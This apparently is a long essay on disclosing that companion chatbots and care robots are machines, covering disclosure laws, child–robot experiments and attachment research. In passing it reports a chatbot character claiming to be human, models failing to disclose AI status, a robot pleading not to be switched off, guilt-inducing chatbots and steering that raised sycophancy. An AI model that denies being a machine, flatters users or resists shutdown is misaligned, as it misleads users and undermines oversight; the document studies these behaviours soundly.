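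In one condition, better understanding was accompanied by a stronger impression that the robot was "thinking". The display didn't change people's judgments of the robot's intelligence. Explaining how a machine works may therefore correct beliefs about its behaviour without making it seem less like a mind, so a team should measure understanding and the impression of a mind separately.

Banks and Li separate the belief that a machine can think and plan from the belief that it can feel. After talking to Replika, their participants rated it 3.9 out of 7 for thinking and planning and 2.3 for feeling. Participants who were more willing beforehand to believe that AI can feel also tended to rate Replika higher for togetherness. A company that tests a companion only on its own sceptical engineers will therefore leave out the customers most likely to believe the companion's claims. Several participants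 also asked the chatbot whether it had a mind or was alive, even in a first conversation on a stranger's phone, so these questions are neither rare nor limited to researchers.

For the care robot, the team could visit the trial households after a month and ask questions with known answers. What was the robot doing while you were in hospital? Can it see you when its eyes are closed? Who else can find out what you tell it? Would it mind being put in a cupboard? The team could also find out whether anyone has changed her plans to keep the robot company. Even if nobody in thirty households made a serious mistake, the true rate could still be nearly 10%, so the team couldn't certify the design from these visits. But if several women say that the robot waited for them, and its logs show that it never said so, the team should examine whether its eyes, its nods or the way it turns towards the door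 gave them that impression.

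## Telling people that they are dealing with a machine

If a woman believes that her care robot waited for her while she was in hospital, announcing that it is a machine would tell her nothing new, because she knew that when she bought it. An announcement still protects people who don't know, and the law now requires one in many places. Designers have to decide who makes the announcement, what it covers, when it comes and how often to repeat it.

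### The legal minimum

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Tobey and colleagues write that all twelve require providers to disclose clearly that the user is communicating with an AI system, not a human. That summary is right, but the duty varies a lot from state to state, and in California it doesn't always extend to adults.

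New York has the shortest rule, a single sentence in the New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025). The operator must notify the user at the beginning of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues. The notice can be spoken or written and must state that the user is not communicating with a human. The rule took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

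California's act, SB 243, is weaker for adults. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires an operator to notify them only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI, and remind the user every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that it's time for a break. An earlier draft, which the California State Assembly summarised, would have given every user a notice at the start and a reminder every three hours. The act sets no starting date for these duties, so they took effect under the state's default rule on 1 January 2026.

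Washington dropped the "reasonable person" test. The Washington State Legislature's *Regulating artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026) requires a notice to everyone from 1 January 2027, given at the beginning of the interaction and every three hours after that, or every hour if the user is a known minor or the chatbot is aimed at minors. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, including when asked, and from producing other output that "refutes or conflicts with" the notice. The Oscar Wilde character that called itself "quite human" in November 2026 would be a problem for its operator there. Relying on one line in the system's instructions would also be a problem, because the UK's AI Security Institute found that such a line often failed to make a model in character disclose that it was an AI.

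California and New York also passed laws in September and October 2026 that restrict how chatbots behave with children. California's law could change chatbots for adults too, because operators must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people learn they are interacting with AI by the time of the first interaction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed only certain parts of the article, as Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) explains. The guidelines cover voice assistants and chatbots inside physical objects, and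 the law firm Gleiss Lutz lists care robots and robotic companion pets among the examples.

The Act makes an exception when the machine's nature is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", as quoted by another law firm, Pinsent Masons. The Slovenian regulator AKOS counts visible mechanical parts and a robotic voice as signs that the AI is obvious, so a care robot with a plastic head might qualify. But a draft of the Commission's guidelines took into account whether the audience was likely to include children, old people or people with disabilities. It also suggested that a robotic pet designed to mimic natural contact with an animal might not qualify, as the law firm Covington reported. A team selling to old people would be unwise to rely on the exception, especially as telling them takes only one sentence on the first day.

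| Law | Who gets a notice, and when | What it must convey | In force from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York, section 1702 | Every user, at the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours | The user is not communicating with a human | 5 November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Adults if a reasonable person would be misled; known minors always, with a reminder every three hours | The chatbot is artificially generated and not human | 1 January 2026 |
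| EU, Article 50(1) | Everyone by the first interaction, unless it is obvious | The person is interacting with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Every user, at the start and every three hours; minors every hour | The chatbot is artificially generated and not human | 1 January 2027 |

Some of these rules may not cover a robot that plays fifty recorded phrases, because Washington's act defines artificial intelligence as the use of machine learning. They would cover a robot that runs on a large language model. The exceptions for smart speakers in California and Washington wouldn't apply to it, since they exclude devices that sustain a relationship with the user or tend to produce an emotional response, and the care robot is meant to do both.

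None of the four texts requires a notice to mention feelings. "I missed you" doesn't clearly conflict with "I am not human", since a dog isn't human and can miss its owner. So a company could probably comply with all four texts without correcting the woman's false belief that she was missed during her week in hospital.

### Who makes the announcement

The laws make companies responsible for this disclosure but don't specify whether it must come from the machine, a screen or a person. Caroline van Straten and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam have run the most relevant experiments on this choice, with children and the small humanoid robot Nao.

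*Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) reports experimental data from 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine. Each child spent about twelve minutes with a Nao robot, which made small talk, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An adult experimenter sat beside them and interrupted 14 times. For half of the children, chosen at random, she explained which human psychological capacities the robot lacked. With the others, she chatted about related topics such as football on television or dragons in fairy tales. The robot said the same things to both groups, and the experimenter's two scripts were almost equally long, at 512 and 514 words.

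When Nao asked about a favourite colour, the experimenter bluntly told the child that robots don't have favourite things, and later that Nao "doesn't feel anything". To show the robot's limits, she also got the child to answer a question about food with "pizza". Nao couldn't respond properly because its computer contained sentences only about fries and pancakes. She then turned the robot to face the wrong way, and it carried on talking and pointing as before.

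Afterwards another researcher asked each child to rate statements about the robot from 1 to 5. These are the averages:

| Measure | Example statement | Heard what the robot lacked | Heard unrelated remarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Being alive | "Nao is a living creature" | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| Mental capacities | "Nao can be happy and angry" | 1.60 | 3.53 |
| Similarity to the child | "Nao thinks like me" | 1.89 | 2.74 |
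| Feeling of being with a person | "It felt as though Nao was a real person" | 3.46 | 3.78 |
| Trust | "Nao can keep one of my secrets" | 3.89 | 4.33 |
| Closeness | "Nao is a friend" | 3.75 | 3.89 |

All the differences except the one in closeness were statistically significant. So the children largely accepted that the robot couldn't think or feel, and trusted it somewhat less, but seem to have liked it about as much. Children of this age also become fond of television characters and imaginary companions, and van Straten and colleagues suggest that closeness may not depend on believing that a companion is alive. In *Children and robots* (University of Amsterdam, 2021), van Straten concluded hopefully that children might get the benefits of a relationship with a robot without anybody deceiving them.

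A later experiment makes that conclusion less secure. In 2020, the group had an adult give the explanation because children find adults more credible, and because a robot that explains what it lacks seems to know itself, which somewhat undermines the explanation. *Transparent robots* (2023) had the robot give the explanation itself, in an experiment with 276 children aged eight to ten. The robot told some of them that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. Those children felt less close to the robot and trusted it less than the children who were not told.

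The two experiments can't show that children forgive the explanation when it comes from an adult but not when it comes from the robot. Each randomly assigned children to hear its explanation or not, which gives good evidence about that explanation's effect, but neither randomly assigned whether an adult or the robot gave it. The later experiment also included some ten-year-olds and had nearly twice as many participants, so it could detect a smaller effect.

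That last difference matters because the 2020 experiment didn't show that closeness stayed the same. Average closeness fell by 0.14 of a point, and the published figures give a 95% confidence interval from a rise of about 0.10 to a fall of about 0.38. Trust fell by 0.44. So closeness could have fallen almost as much as trust did without the experiment detecting it, and who gave the explanation may have made no difference. To find out, researchers would have to compare three groups, one that hears the explanation from an adult, one that hears it from the robot and one that doesn't hear it.

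In the 2023 experiment, children who heard the robot's explanation anthropomorphised it less, which statistically accounted for at least part of the fall in both closeness and trust. They also saw the robot as less similar to themselves, which helped account for the fall in closeness but not in trust. The explanation was randomly assigned but these perceptions were not, so a child who liked the robot less for some other reason might also have rated it as less human.

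*The wizard and I* (2022), another of the group's experiments, suggests that hearing a robot talk about itself isn't enough to put children off. The researchers had 168 children aged seven to ten meet Nao once, and varied whether the robot described itself and whether the children could see that a person was controlling it. According to the summary by van Straten, Peter and Kühne, seeing the remote control made the robot seem less autonomous and less humanlike, and hearing the robot describe itself made it seem less similar to the child. Neither changed how close the children felt to the robot or how much they trusted it.

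Remote control also complicates the 2020 experiment. While the experimenter explained what the robot couldn't do, an assistant in the room was operating it, and most of the children didn't realise this. The researchers told them only afterwards that it didn't work by itself. This was a reasonable way to keep the robot's behaviour constant, but it shows that an accurate account of a robot's mind can leave out the person controlling it. The same problem arises if a nurse at a call centre sometimes speaks through a care robot.

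A fall in trust isn't necessarily bad. Three of the four statements about trust were general, such as "Nao is honest", but the fourth was about keeping a secret, and a child who doubts that a connected robot can keep secrets may be right. The children who heard the explanations still rated their trust at nearly 4 out of 5 on average. Van Straten and colleagues considered whether these children trusted the robot less because it seemed to have withheld what the experimenter then revealed. If that were the whole explanation, a robot that volunteered the information should have kept children's trust, but in the 2023 study it didn't.

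For the care robot, it is probably best to have both a person and the robot explain that it is a machine. A person can demonstrate its limits at the start, answer questions and notice when the woman looks puzzled. The robot has to answer questions about itself when nobody else is there. The team shouldn't leave the explanation to a nurse just to protect the woman's affection for the robot, since the evidence for that benefit is weak.

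### Machine status or lack of feelings

New York's legislators considered requiring AI companions to disclose more than that they are not human. The New York State Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025), a bill introduced that March, would have required a notice that the companion was a computer program and that "it is unable to feel human emotion". Written notices would have needed bold capitals of at least 16 points. The enacted section contains none of these requirements, but in February 2026 a Michigan State University article still attributed the statement about emotion to the law.

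There is a good argument for the bill's aim. Before 2020, three research teams had told children that a robot was a machine, shown them how it worked or let them control it, and the children still treated it as a companion or credited it with feelings. Van Straten and colleagues point out that children see no contradiction in a robot being built by people and having a mind. So they explained directly to children that the robot had no mind, and the children's beliefs changed a great deal. The earlier teams also used cruder measures, such as group discussions and yes-or-no questions, which may account for some of the difference. But the care robot's owner seems to be in the same position as the children in the earlier studies, because she knows that it's a machine and still thinks that it missed her.

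Nobody can currently prove that the bill's sentence is true of every system. "I was on standby all week" is safer because it can be confirmed from the robot's logs, and it corrects the mistake she actually made.

Admitting that it has no feelings need not make the robot less credible about pills. *The Minds That Matter* (Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, 2025) reports three studies in which 287 children aged six to nine were told that identical-looking robots had different kinds of mind. On factual matters, the children trusted a robot that could think and perceive over one that had feelings. On social matters, they showed no such preference. The studies used descriptions of robots rather than months of living with one, and the differences emerged only at about seven or eight. Still, the results suggest that people can treat knowledge and feeling as separate reasons for trust.

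Experiments with adults show that labelling a supportive message as AI-written can make the recipient feel less heard. In 2024, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak tested the effect of who wrote a message separately from the effect of who the recipient thought had written it. Messages written by AI made people feel more heard than those written by humans, but people felt less heard when they believed that a message came from AI. A label could therefore reduce the comfort someone takes from a message, even if the message is better than one a neighbour would have written.

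Matan Rubin and colleagues reported much larger tests in 2025. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, people described an emotional situation and received an AI-written reply, which the researchers labelled as coming from either a human or AI. They rated the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. This difference appeared mainly in replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them. Participants who suspected that a human had used AI to write the reply also rated it lower.

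The penalty for labeling a reply as AI is largest for claims like "I feel your pain", which an honest robot shouldn't make anyway, and smaller for replies that show it has understood the problem. Companies can't reliably avoid the penalty by hiding the AI, because people can guess. These experiments measured reactions to short exchanges, so they don't show whether the penalty persists after someone has used a companion for a year.

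In an older experiment, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner had 98 people talk online to a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a person, although a person always wrote the replies. Talking about their feelings helped participants as much when they thought the partner was a chatbot as when they thought it was a person. The sample was small enough to miss a modest difference. The experiment also measured how people benefited from confiding, whereas the later studies measured what they thought of a reply. Somebody may well feel better after talking but rate the listener's sympathy rather low.

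### When to say it

Companies have a commercial reason to delay telling customers that they are dealing with a machine. In a field experiment published in 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues had chatbots and human staff make sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient staff. When the chatbot disclosed that it was a machine before the conversation began, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers thought it was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, though its abilities were the same. Purchases fell less when the chatbot disclosed this later.

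In another experiment from 2019, Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each can gain by cheating the other. Bots were better than human players at getting their partners to cooperate, but only when the partners thought the bots were human. This is a harder case than the sales call because the deceived players benefited too.

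The 80% figure is a poor forecast for a companion product, because attitudes to AI have changed since 2019 and a sales call from a stranger is different from a robot that someone chose to have at home. It is an even weaker argument for disclosing late. If customers decide differently once they know they are dealing with a machine, a company that delays telling them is using their ignorance to make the sale. Companies should tell people before they confide, buy or agree to anything, which for a care robot means before it arrives in the house.

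A robot should tell users whenever control passes between the machine and a person. If a nurse starts speaking through the robot, "I'm a machine" becomes false, and the user may tell the nurse something meant only for a machine. Telling the user when the machine takes over again is just as important, because the user may otherwise think the nurse is still listening.

A robot that gives scheduled notices that it is a machine still needs to answer honestly when someone asks directly, because a notice doesn't help a person who asks hours later.

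### The dispute over reminders

New York and Washington require chatbots to give users repeated reminders that they are talking to AI, and California requires this for minors. Researchers disagree about whether the repetition helps. New York legislator Alex Bores defends it in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). He says that people know they are talking to AI but start to treat it like a human and have feelings to match, and that a reminder "interrupts that process".

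People can know that they are talking to a machine without having it in mind, which is a better argument for reminders than the common one that users forget. Students have been polite to a computer while denying that it deserved politeness. A reminder can work like a speed limit sign, which may slow a driver who already knows the limit. Reminders also reach people who missed the first notice, such as a visiting grandchild, and people whose idea of the machine has changed during months of role-play.

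Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued against mandatory reminders in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. Their reasons appear in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* and Higley's *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (2026). Several studies have found that people with strong attachments to chatbots already know that the chatbots aren't human. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy & Technology likewise points out that most users already know this. Reminders may not prevent attachment if it isn't caused by not knowing this.

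More surprisingly, they claim that reminders could strengthen attachment. People confide in a chatbot partly because it won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. An "I'm not human" notice might therefore remind a teenager why it feels safe to keep talking. The researchers also worry that reminders could cause distress. Some users get real support from a companion chatbot but are sad that it's artificial, and a reminder brings up that sadness when they may feel they have nobody else. The researchers warn that, in the most extreme cases, a vulnerable user might come to think of death as a way to join the chatbot. They want to keep reminders but find out how to word them and when to pause them.

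The evidence is uneven on both sides:

- **Attached users already know.** This rests on studies of existing users. It shows that knowledge and attachment can go together, but not that a reminder has no effect, because the same users might have become more attached without one.
- **Believing that a listener is a machine makes people confide more.** There is experimental support for this. In 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues told some people that an animated interviewer was automated and others that a person was controlling it. Those who thought it was automated were less afraid to disclose things and showed more sadness. But this compared two introductions in a single interview, and didn't test a repeated notice to someone who already knew.
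- **Confiding increases closeness.** Decades of research support this in general. Nobody seems to have shown the full sequence, in which a reminder leads to more confiding and the confiding to a stronger attachment.
- **Reminders distress lonely people.** This is a reasonable inference from what users say about the sadness of having an artificial companion. It isn't a measured effect of mandatory notices.
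- **Reminders could contribute to a suicide.** The researchers cite a young person's final message about joining the chatbot. That is a serious reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a reminder played any part.
- **Interruptions weaken attachment.** Bores offers a plausible mechanism and no experiment.

The Amsterdam experiments come closest to testing repetition. Fourteen remarks in twelve minutes, far more than any law demands, lowered children's trust without any sign of making them feel closer to the robot. When the robot gave the explanation itself, the children felt less close to it. These results are weak evidence for Bores's position and against the idea that such statements increase attachment. But the children were in an experiment with somebody else's robot. The dispute is about people like a lonely man who has talked to the same companion every night for two years, and he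 might react quite differently.

The three-hour reminders also reach mainly the heaviest users. Somebody in New York who chats with her robot for twenty minutes every evening gets up to 365 notices a year, all at the start of a conversation, and presumably starts to ignore them. Somebody who talks for seven hours without a break gets the opening notice and two reminders. Heavy users may have the most to gain from these interruptions if Bores is right, but the most to lose if Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right.

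On present evidence, a notice at the start is easy to defend because it takes little effort and protects anyone who doesn't know they are dealing with a machine. The evidence on repeated notices is too weak to be confident either way. Companies must comply with the law regardless, and the New York and Washington provisions make no exception for a user in distress. Companies do have some choice over the form, since New York accepts a written notice and Washington requires only that it be clear and conspicuous. If a woman is crying, the robot can therefore show the notice on its screen while it keeps helping her reach someone, instead of stopping to announce that it isn't a person.

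### A disclosure plan for the care robot

Suppose the team sells the talking version of the care robot, which has a small screen, to adults in New York, Washington and the EU. This plan is meant to meet the strictest rule among the three on each point, and to correct false beliefs that the legally required notices don't address.

| Moment | Who tells her | What she hears or reads | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
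| Before she buys it | The company, in its advertising and on the box | "A talking machine for tablet reminders. It uses AI, and it stores what you tell it." | She can decide before she has grown fond of it |
| Setting it up | A trained installer, with a relative there if she likes | A demonstration: the installer leaves the room, comes back and shows her the log of what the robot did meanwhile | She sees that it wasn't waiting, and can ask questions |
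| Its first words | The robot | "Hello. I'm an AI machine, not a person. I'll remind you about your tablets." | It meets the EU's deadline and the American rules on opening notices |
| Each new conversation | The screen, with speech once a day | "AI machine, not a person", in large letters that stay visible | Washington requires a notice each time, but she needn't hear it ten times a day |
| Every three hours of continued conversation | The screen, and the robot at the next natural pause | "We've been talking for three hours. I'm a machine, not a person. Shall we stop for some tea?" | The law requires the notice, and a break gives it some purpose |
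| She is in distress when a notice is due | The screen only | The same written notice, while the robot offers to ring her daughter or a helpline | It complies without making her feel dismissed |
| She asks what it is, or whether it missed her | The robot, at once | "I'm a machine. I was on standby while you were away, so I wasn't waiting for you." | Her question shows which belief needs correcting |
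| A nurse takes over the voice | The nurse, and a change of colour on the screen | "This is Maria, a nurse. I'm a person, and I'm speaking through the robot." Then: "I'm going now. The machine is back." | She knows who is listening |

Washington's act doesn't define when an interaction begins or ends, which makes it hard to apply to a robot that says a few words every hour all day. The team could have the robot repeat the opening notice when conversation resumes after more than a few minutes of silence, but keep the three-hour clock running until a much longer break. This produces more notices than a narrower reading of the act would, but most of them appear on the screen. If the woman has poor eyesight, the robot should speak the notices, because the screen isn't conspicuous to her.

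The installer's demonstration is the part most similar to what changed children's minds in Amsterdam, but it is also the most expensive. If the team considers replacing it with a leaflet to save money, it could first try both in the trial households and ask people there a month later what they think the robot does while its owner is out.

The same trial could also provide some of the missing evidence about reminders. In New York, where the law allows the daily notice to be either spoken or written, the team could have the robot speak it in half the households and show the same words on the screen in the other half. After three months, the team could compare what people in each group believe about the robot, how much they confide in it, how lonely they feel and whether the notice upsets them. The team should agree beforehand on how much distress would make it stop the spoken version. If the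 people who hear the notice every morning confide more and feel worse than those who read it, that would be experimental support for Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's worry, and the team should move the notice to the screen for everyone who can read it.

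## Measuring engagement and attachment

To run its trial of spoken and written notices, the team needs to measure how much a woman confides in her robot, how lonely she is and how much the robot means to her. Researchers have no agreed way to measure these things. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) mentions a review that found more than fifty measures across 71 studies of companionship with machines. A team that picks an unsuitable measure can easily mistake politeness for affection.

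### Questionnaires

Most studies use questionnaires, which are cheap and quick. These five give an idea of the range:

| Questionnaire | What people rate | Sample item | What a high score leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Godspeed | How humanlike, lively, likeable, intelligent and safe a robot seems | A scale from "artificial" to "lifelike" | Whether they think it has a mind or just moves well |
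| Robotic Social Attributes Scale | How well 18 words fit the robot, covering warmth, competence and discomfort | "Compassionate" | Whether they mean its manner or its feelings |
| User Engagement Scale | Absorption, ease of use, appearance and reward | "I lost myself in this experience" | Whether the time did them any good |
| Working Alliance Inventory | Agreement with a therapist about goals and tasks, and the bond between them | Whether the therapist likes them | Whether they are right |
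| AI Attachment Scale | Closeness to AI, use of it for company, and respect for it | "I look forward to interacting with AI" | Whether they would miss one particular system |

Someone can rate a robot as lifelike on the Godspeed questionnaire and mean only that it is lifelike as a puppet is, so the score doesn't show what she thinks is going on inside the robot. When Bickmore's group used the Working Alliance Inventory to rate Laura, a virtual exercise adviser, Laura scored higher if users believed she liked them, which an honest designer would not want them to believe. A team can still use the inventory, but it should report the item about being liked separately and treat a high score on it as a warning.

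Clear statements about a machine's feelings are hard to write. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) turned users' descriptions of their AI companions into 51 statements, which three experts reviewed. One expert objected that "I feel that the AI genuinely cares about me" combined whether the AI seems sincere with whether it seems to care. The words "I feel that" are also ambiguous, because a user can have the impression that the AI cares without believing that it does.

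Some attachment scales also measure other things. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) describes the 15-item AI Attachment Scale, which includes "I try to treat AI respectfully". A polite person could agree with that without being attached to an AI. Khan and Blagrove point out that another questionnaire has the same name but a different structure. They also discuss a review of 30 studies of attachment to robots, all of which relied on self-reports. Some of the studies took their questions from scales of romantic love, customer service or attitudes to products.

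Newer scales go through more checks. *Measuring Love Toward AI* (2026) developed a scale of romantic love in four phases with three separate samples. Such checks can show that people answer consistently and that their answers fit with related measures, but not what people would do if the machine broke.

Attachment also has a stricter meaning in developmental psychology. A child is attached to a person if she goes to that person for comfort when she is frightened (a safe haven) and sets off from that person to explore when she isn't (a secure base). De Freitas argues that users treat companion chatbots as both, though he considers the evidence for the secure base tentative. Khan and Blagrove set a higher standard, asking researchers to observe whether a distressed person turns to the machine, whether it calms her, and whether she prefers it to an identical one.

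They are right that a survey can't establish any of this. But a designer rarely needs to settle whether a bond meets the strict definition. If a widower would be distraught without his robot, the company has a responsibility to him whatever psychologists call the bond.

### Logs, bodily signals and the off switch

Usage logs can reveal errors in people's memories of how much they use AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks. Two weeks after the ban ended, they reported spending much less time on AI than a comparison group did, but ChatGPT records shared by some participants showed no significant difference. Perhaps people who had been paid to abstain wanted to believe that abstaining had changed them. With records from only 326 people, however, the study may have missed a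 real difference.

A log also doesn't show why somebody stayed. A woman might talk to a chatbot for an hour because she was enjoying herself, because she couldn't get a clear answer about her tablets, or because the chatbot had made her feel guilty about leaving.

Heart rate and sweating are harder to fake than answers to questions, but a racing heart can mean delight or alarm. In *A New Perspective on Robot Ethics through Investigating Human–Robot Interactions*, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2021) describe having trouble with such measures when 14 older people talked to a Pepper robot. Finger sensors, which detect sweat by measuring how well the skin conducts electricity, gave readings of 0.02 to 0.07 microsiemens, well below the reliable range of 1 to 20. The same sensors had worked on the researchers and their colleagues. Heart-rate variability didn't change with the robot's behaviour,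 and changes in people's voices followed no consistent pattern. Video showed people laughing when they had badly misjudged the length of the Great Wall of China, but this laughter wasn't evidence of how the robot's manner affected them.

Khan and Blagrove suggest measuring whether a robot reduces the body's response to mild stress. Comparing a person's own robot with an identical, unfamiliar one would show whether the effect depends on that particular robot. They cite a study of a care home where residents' stress hormone levels improved in the month after two robot seals arrived. The study had no comparison group, so anything new and interesting might have had the same effect.

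Researchers can also observe what people are willing to do to a robot. *It was Tragic* (2025), a study of a robot's shutdown, summarises several experiments on switching robots off. In a 2007 experiment, people hesitated more over switching off an intelligent, pleasant robot than over a less intelligent, less agreeable one. In 2018, Aike Horstmann and colleagues had a Nao robot beg some participants not to switch it off, and 13 of the 43 who heard this left it on.

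These people had only just met the robot, so their reluctance to turn it off can hardly show a lasting bond. They may have been startled, or thought that the experimenters wanted them to obey it. Asking someone to turn off a robot is a better test of attachment when they have lived with it for months and it doesn't plead. Even then, the team should check what the shutdown looks like, because participants in *It was Tragic* interpreted a robot's standard turn-off movement very negatively.

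Offering a replacement may reveal more about attachment. Khan and Blagrove report that some bomb-disposal operators turned down an identical new robot and wanted to repair their own, although nobody had designed it to be lovable.

### The novelty effect

People often respond more strongly to a new machine than to the same machine a month later, which researchers call the novelty effect. Of the 30 studies in the review that Khan and Blagrove discuss, 16 lasted less than a day and only five lasted two months or more. Much of the evidence on attachment to robots therefore comes from the period when the novelty effect is strongest.

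Novelty can lower scores as well as raise them. The older people who met Pepper had fewer negative feelings over the weeks and found it easier to use. Scores from a first session may therefore be too high for a lively machine and too low for a plain one.

### Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied relationship-seeking behaviour in a chatbot. A chatbot behaves this way when it tries to build a bond with the user, such as by claiming feelings or showing a personal interest in them. They made five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B that differed in how strongly they showed this behaviour.

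A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Using thousands of pairs of relationship-seeking and impersonal replies, the researchers found a list, *v*, that pushes the model towards relationship-seeking. While the model was running, they added a multiple of *v* to its own numbers, *h*:

h′ = h + λv

The five versions of the model were set at λ = −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. The model was cold and formal at −1, unchanged at 0 and most sociable at +1. Telling the model to be friendly would have been simpler, but in simulated conversations a user could talk a model out of that instruction and could barely change how a steered model behaved.

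The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and race, and randomly assigned each to one version. A third had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year. For four weeks, participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed their emotional lives or government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the final session. In a separate study, another 1,506 people talked to the AI once and answered questions again about a month later.

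The table compares the two warm versions (positive λ) with the two cold ones (negative λ). Most scores run from 0 to 100, and the health scores are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
| --- | --- |
| Engaging, averaged over the month | +7.4 |
| Likeable, averaged over the month | +5.4 |
| Helpful, averaged over the month | +0.2 (not significant) |
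| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Felt understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Saw the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Thought that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Thought that AI really is conscious or has feelings | +4.9 |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after the month | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

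**Appeal.** In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. Ratings of the warm versions then fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so the gap closed by 0.36 points a session. There are 19 steps from session 1 to session 20:

11 − (19 × 0.36) ≈ 4.2

A company that tested only one session would have overstated the warm versions' lead at the end of the month by a factor of more than two and a half. Slightly over half of the drop in the lead came from people growing to like the cold versions more. If the lead kept shrinking at the same rate, it would disappear after about 12 more sessions, though it might well level off first. The same problem affects training, because companies typically train models on preferences from single conversations.

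Appeal and attachment both peaked at a warmth setting of λ = +0.5, so more warmth wasn't always better. Kirk and colleagues graded 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model scored about +0.28, closer to that peak than to zero.

**Separation distress.** Every Friday, people rated their agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Their ratings rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster with the warm versions. Ratings also rose with the cold versions, mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. People felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by the warm versions. Agreement with the statement is a reasonable sign of attachment, but people could also agree because they miss a daily routine rather than the AI.

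**Goodbyes.** At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, then let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Still, 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than those who finished immediately (65.6 versus 35.9).

Kirk and colleagues write that people were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session, but their figure of 2.02 is an odds ratio. With 44% saying goodbye after a month, that ratio implies about 28% after a single session, so people were about one and a half times as likely to say goodbye after a month. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the single-session and month-long studies, so something other than the extra weeks may explain part of the difference.

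On average, people were about as likely to say goodbye to a cold version as to a warm one, partly because many said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those who did, 16% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Perhaps they had hoped it would become warmer. People can also say goodbye out of politeness or curiosity, so a goodbye alone is weak evidence of attachment.

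On average, people still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend, but the AI's warmth moved their ratings 14.5 points towards "friend". This difference appeared by the end of the first week and then stayed about the same.

The effect on beliefs about consciousness matters more for honest self-representation. A month with a warm version of the chatbot made participants more inclined to think that AI assistants in general are conscious, though most still thought they aren't. A single conversation had no detectable effect. Since a chatbot's claims about its own feelings aren't evidence either way, the warm versions changed people's answers to a factual question without giving them any better reason for those answers.

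**Wellbeing.** People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a warm version, but the benefit shrank over the month. Standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general wellbeing showed no lasting difference between people who used warm and cold versions. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on emotional health was −0.05 to +0.05 SD, so four weeks of warmth is unlikely to have done much good or harm on average. These results only compare warm AI with cold AI, and people might have fared better or worse without any AI. People who discussed their emotions ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy.

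The trial also tested memory separately from warmth. People clearly noticed whether the model remembered them, but memory didn't affect how much they liked it. It did make the model seem slightly more like a friend, and AI in general seem slightly more conscious.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their model was far smaller than the leading ones. They also studied the general population, whereas the worst reported harms involve vulnerable people. Participants were paid to talk on a schedule, unlike someone who opens an app because nobody else is awake. Steering the model toward warmth also raised its rate of sycophancy, from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest in tests that went a little beyond the trial's range. People may therefore have enjoyed the agreement of some of the warm versions as much as their friendliness.

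### Wanting without liking

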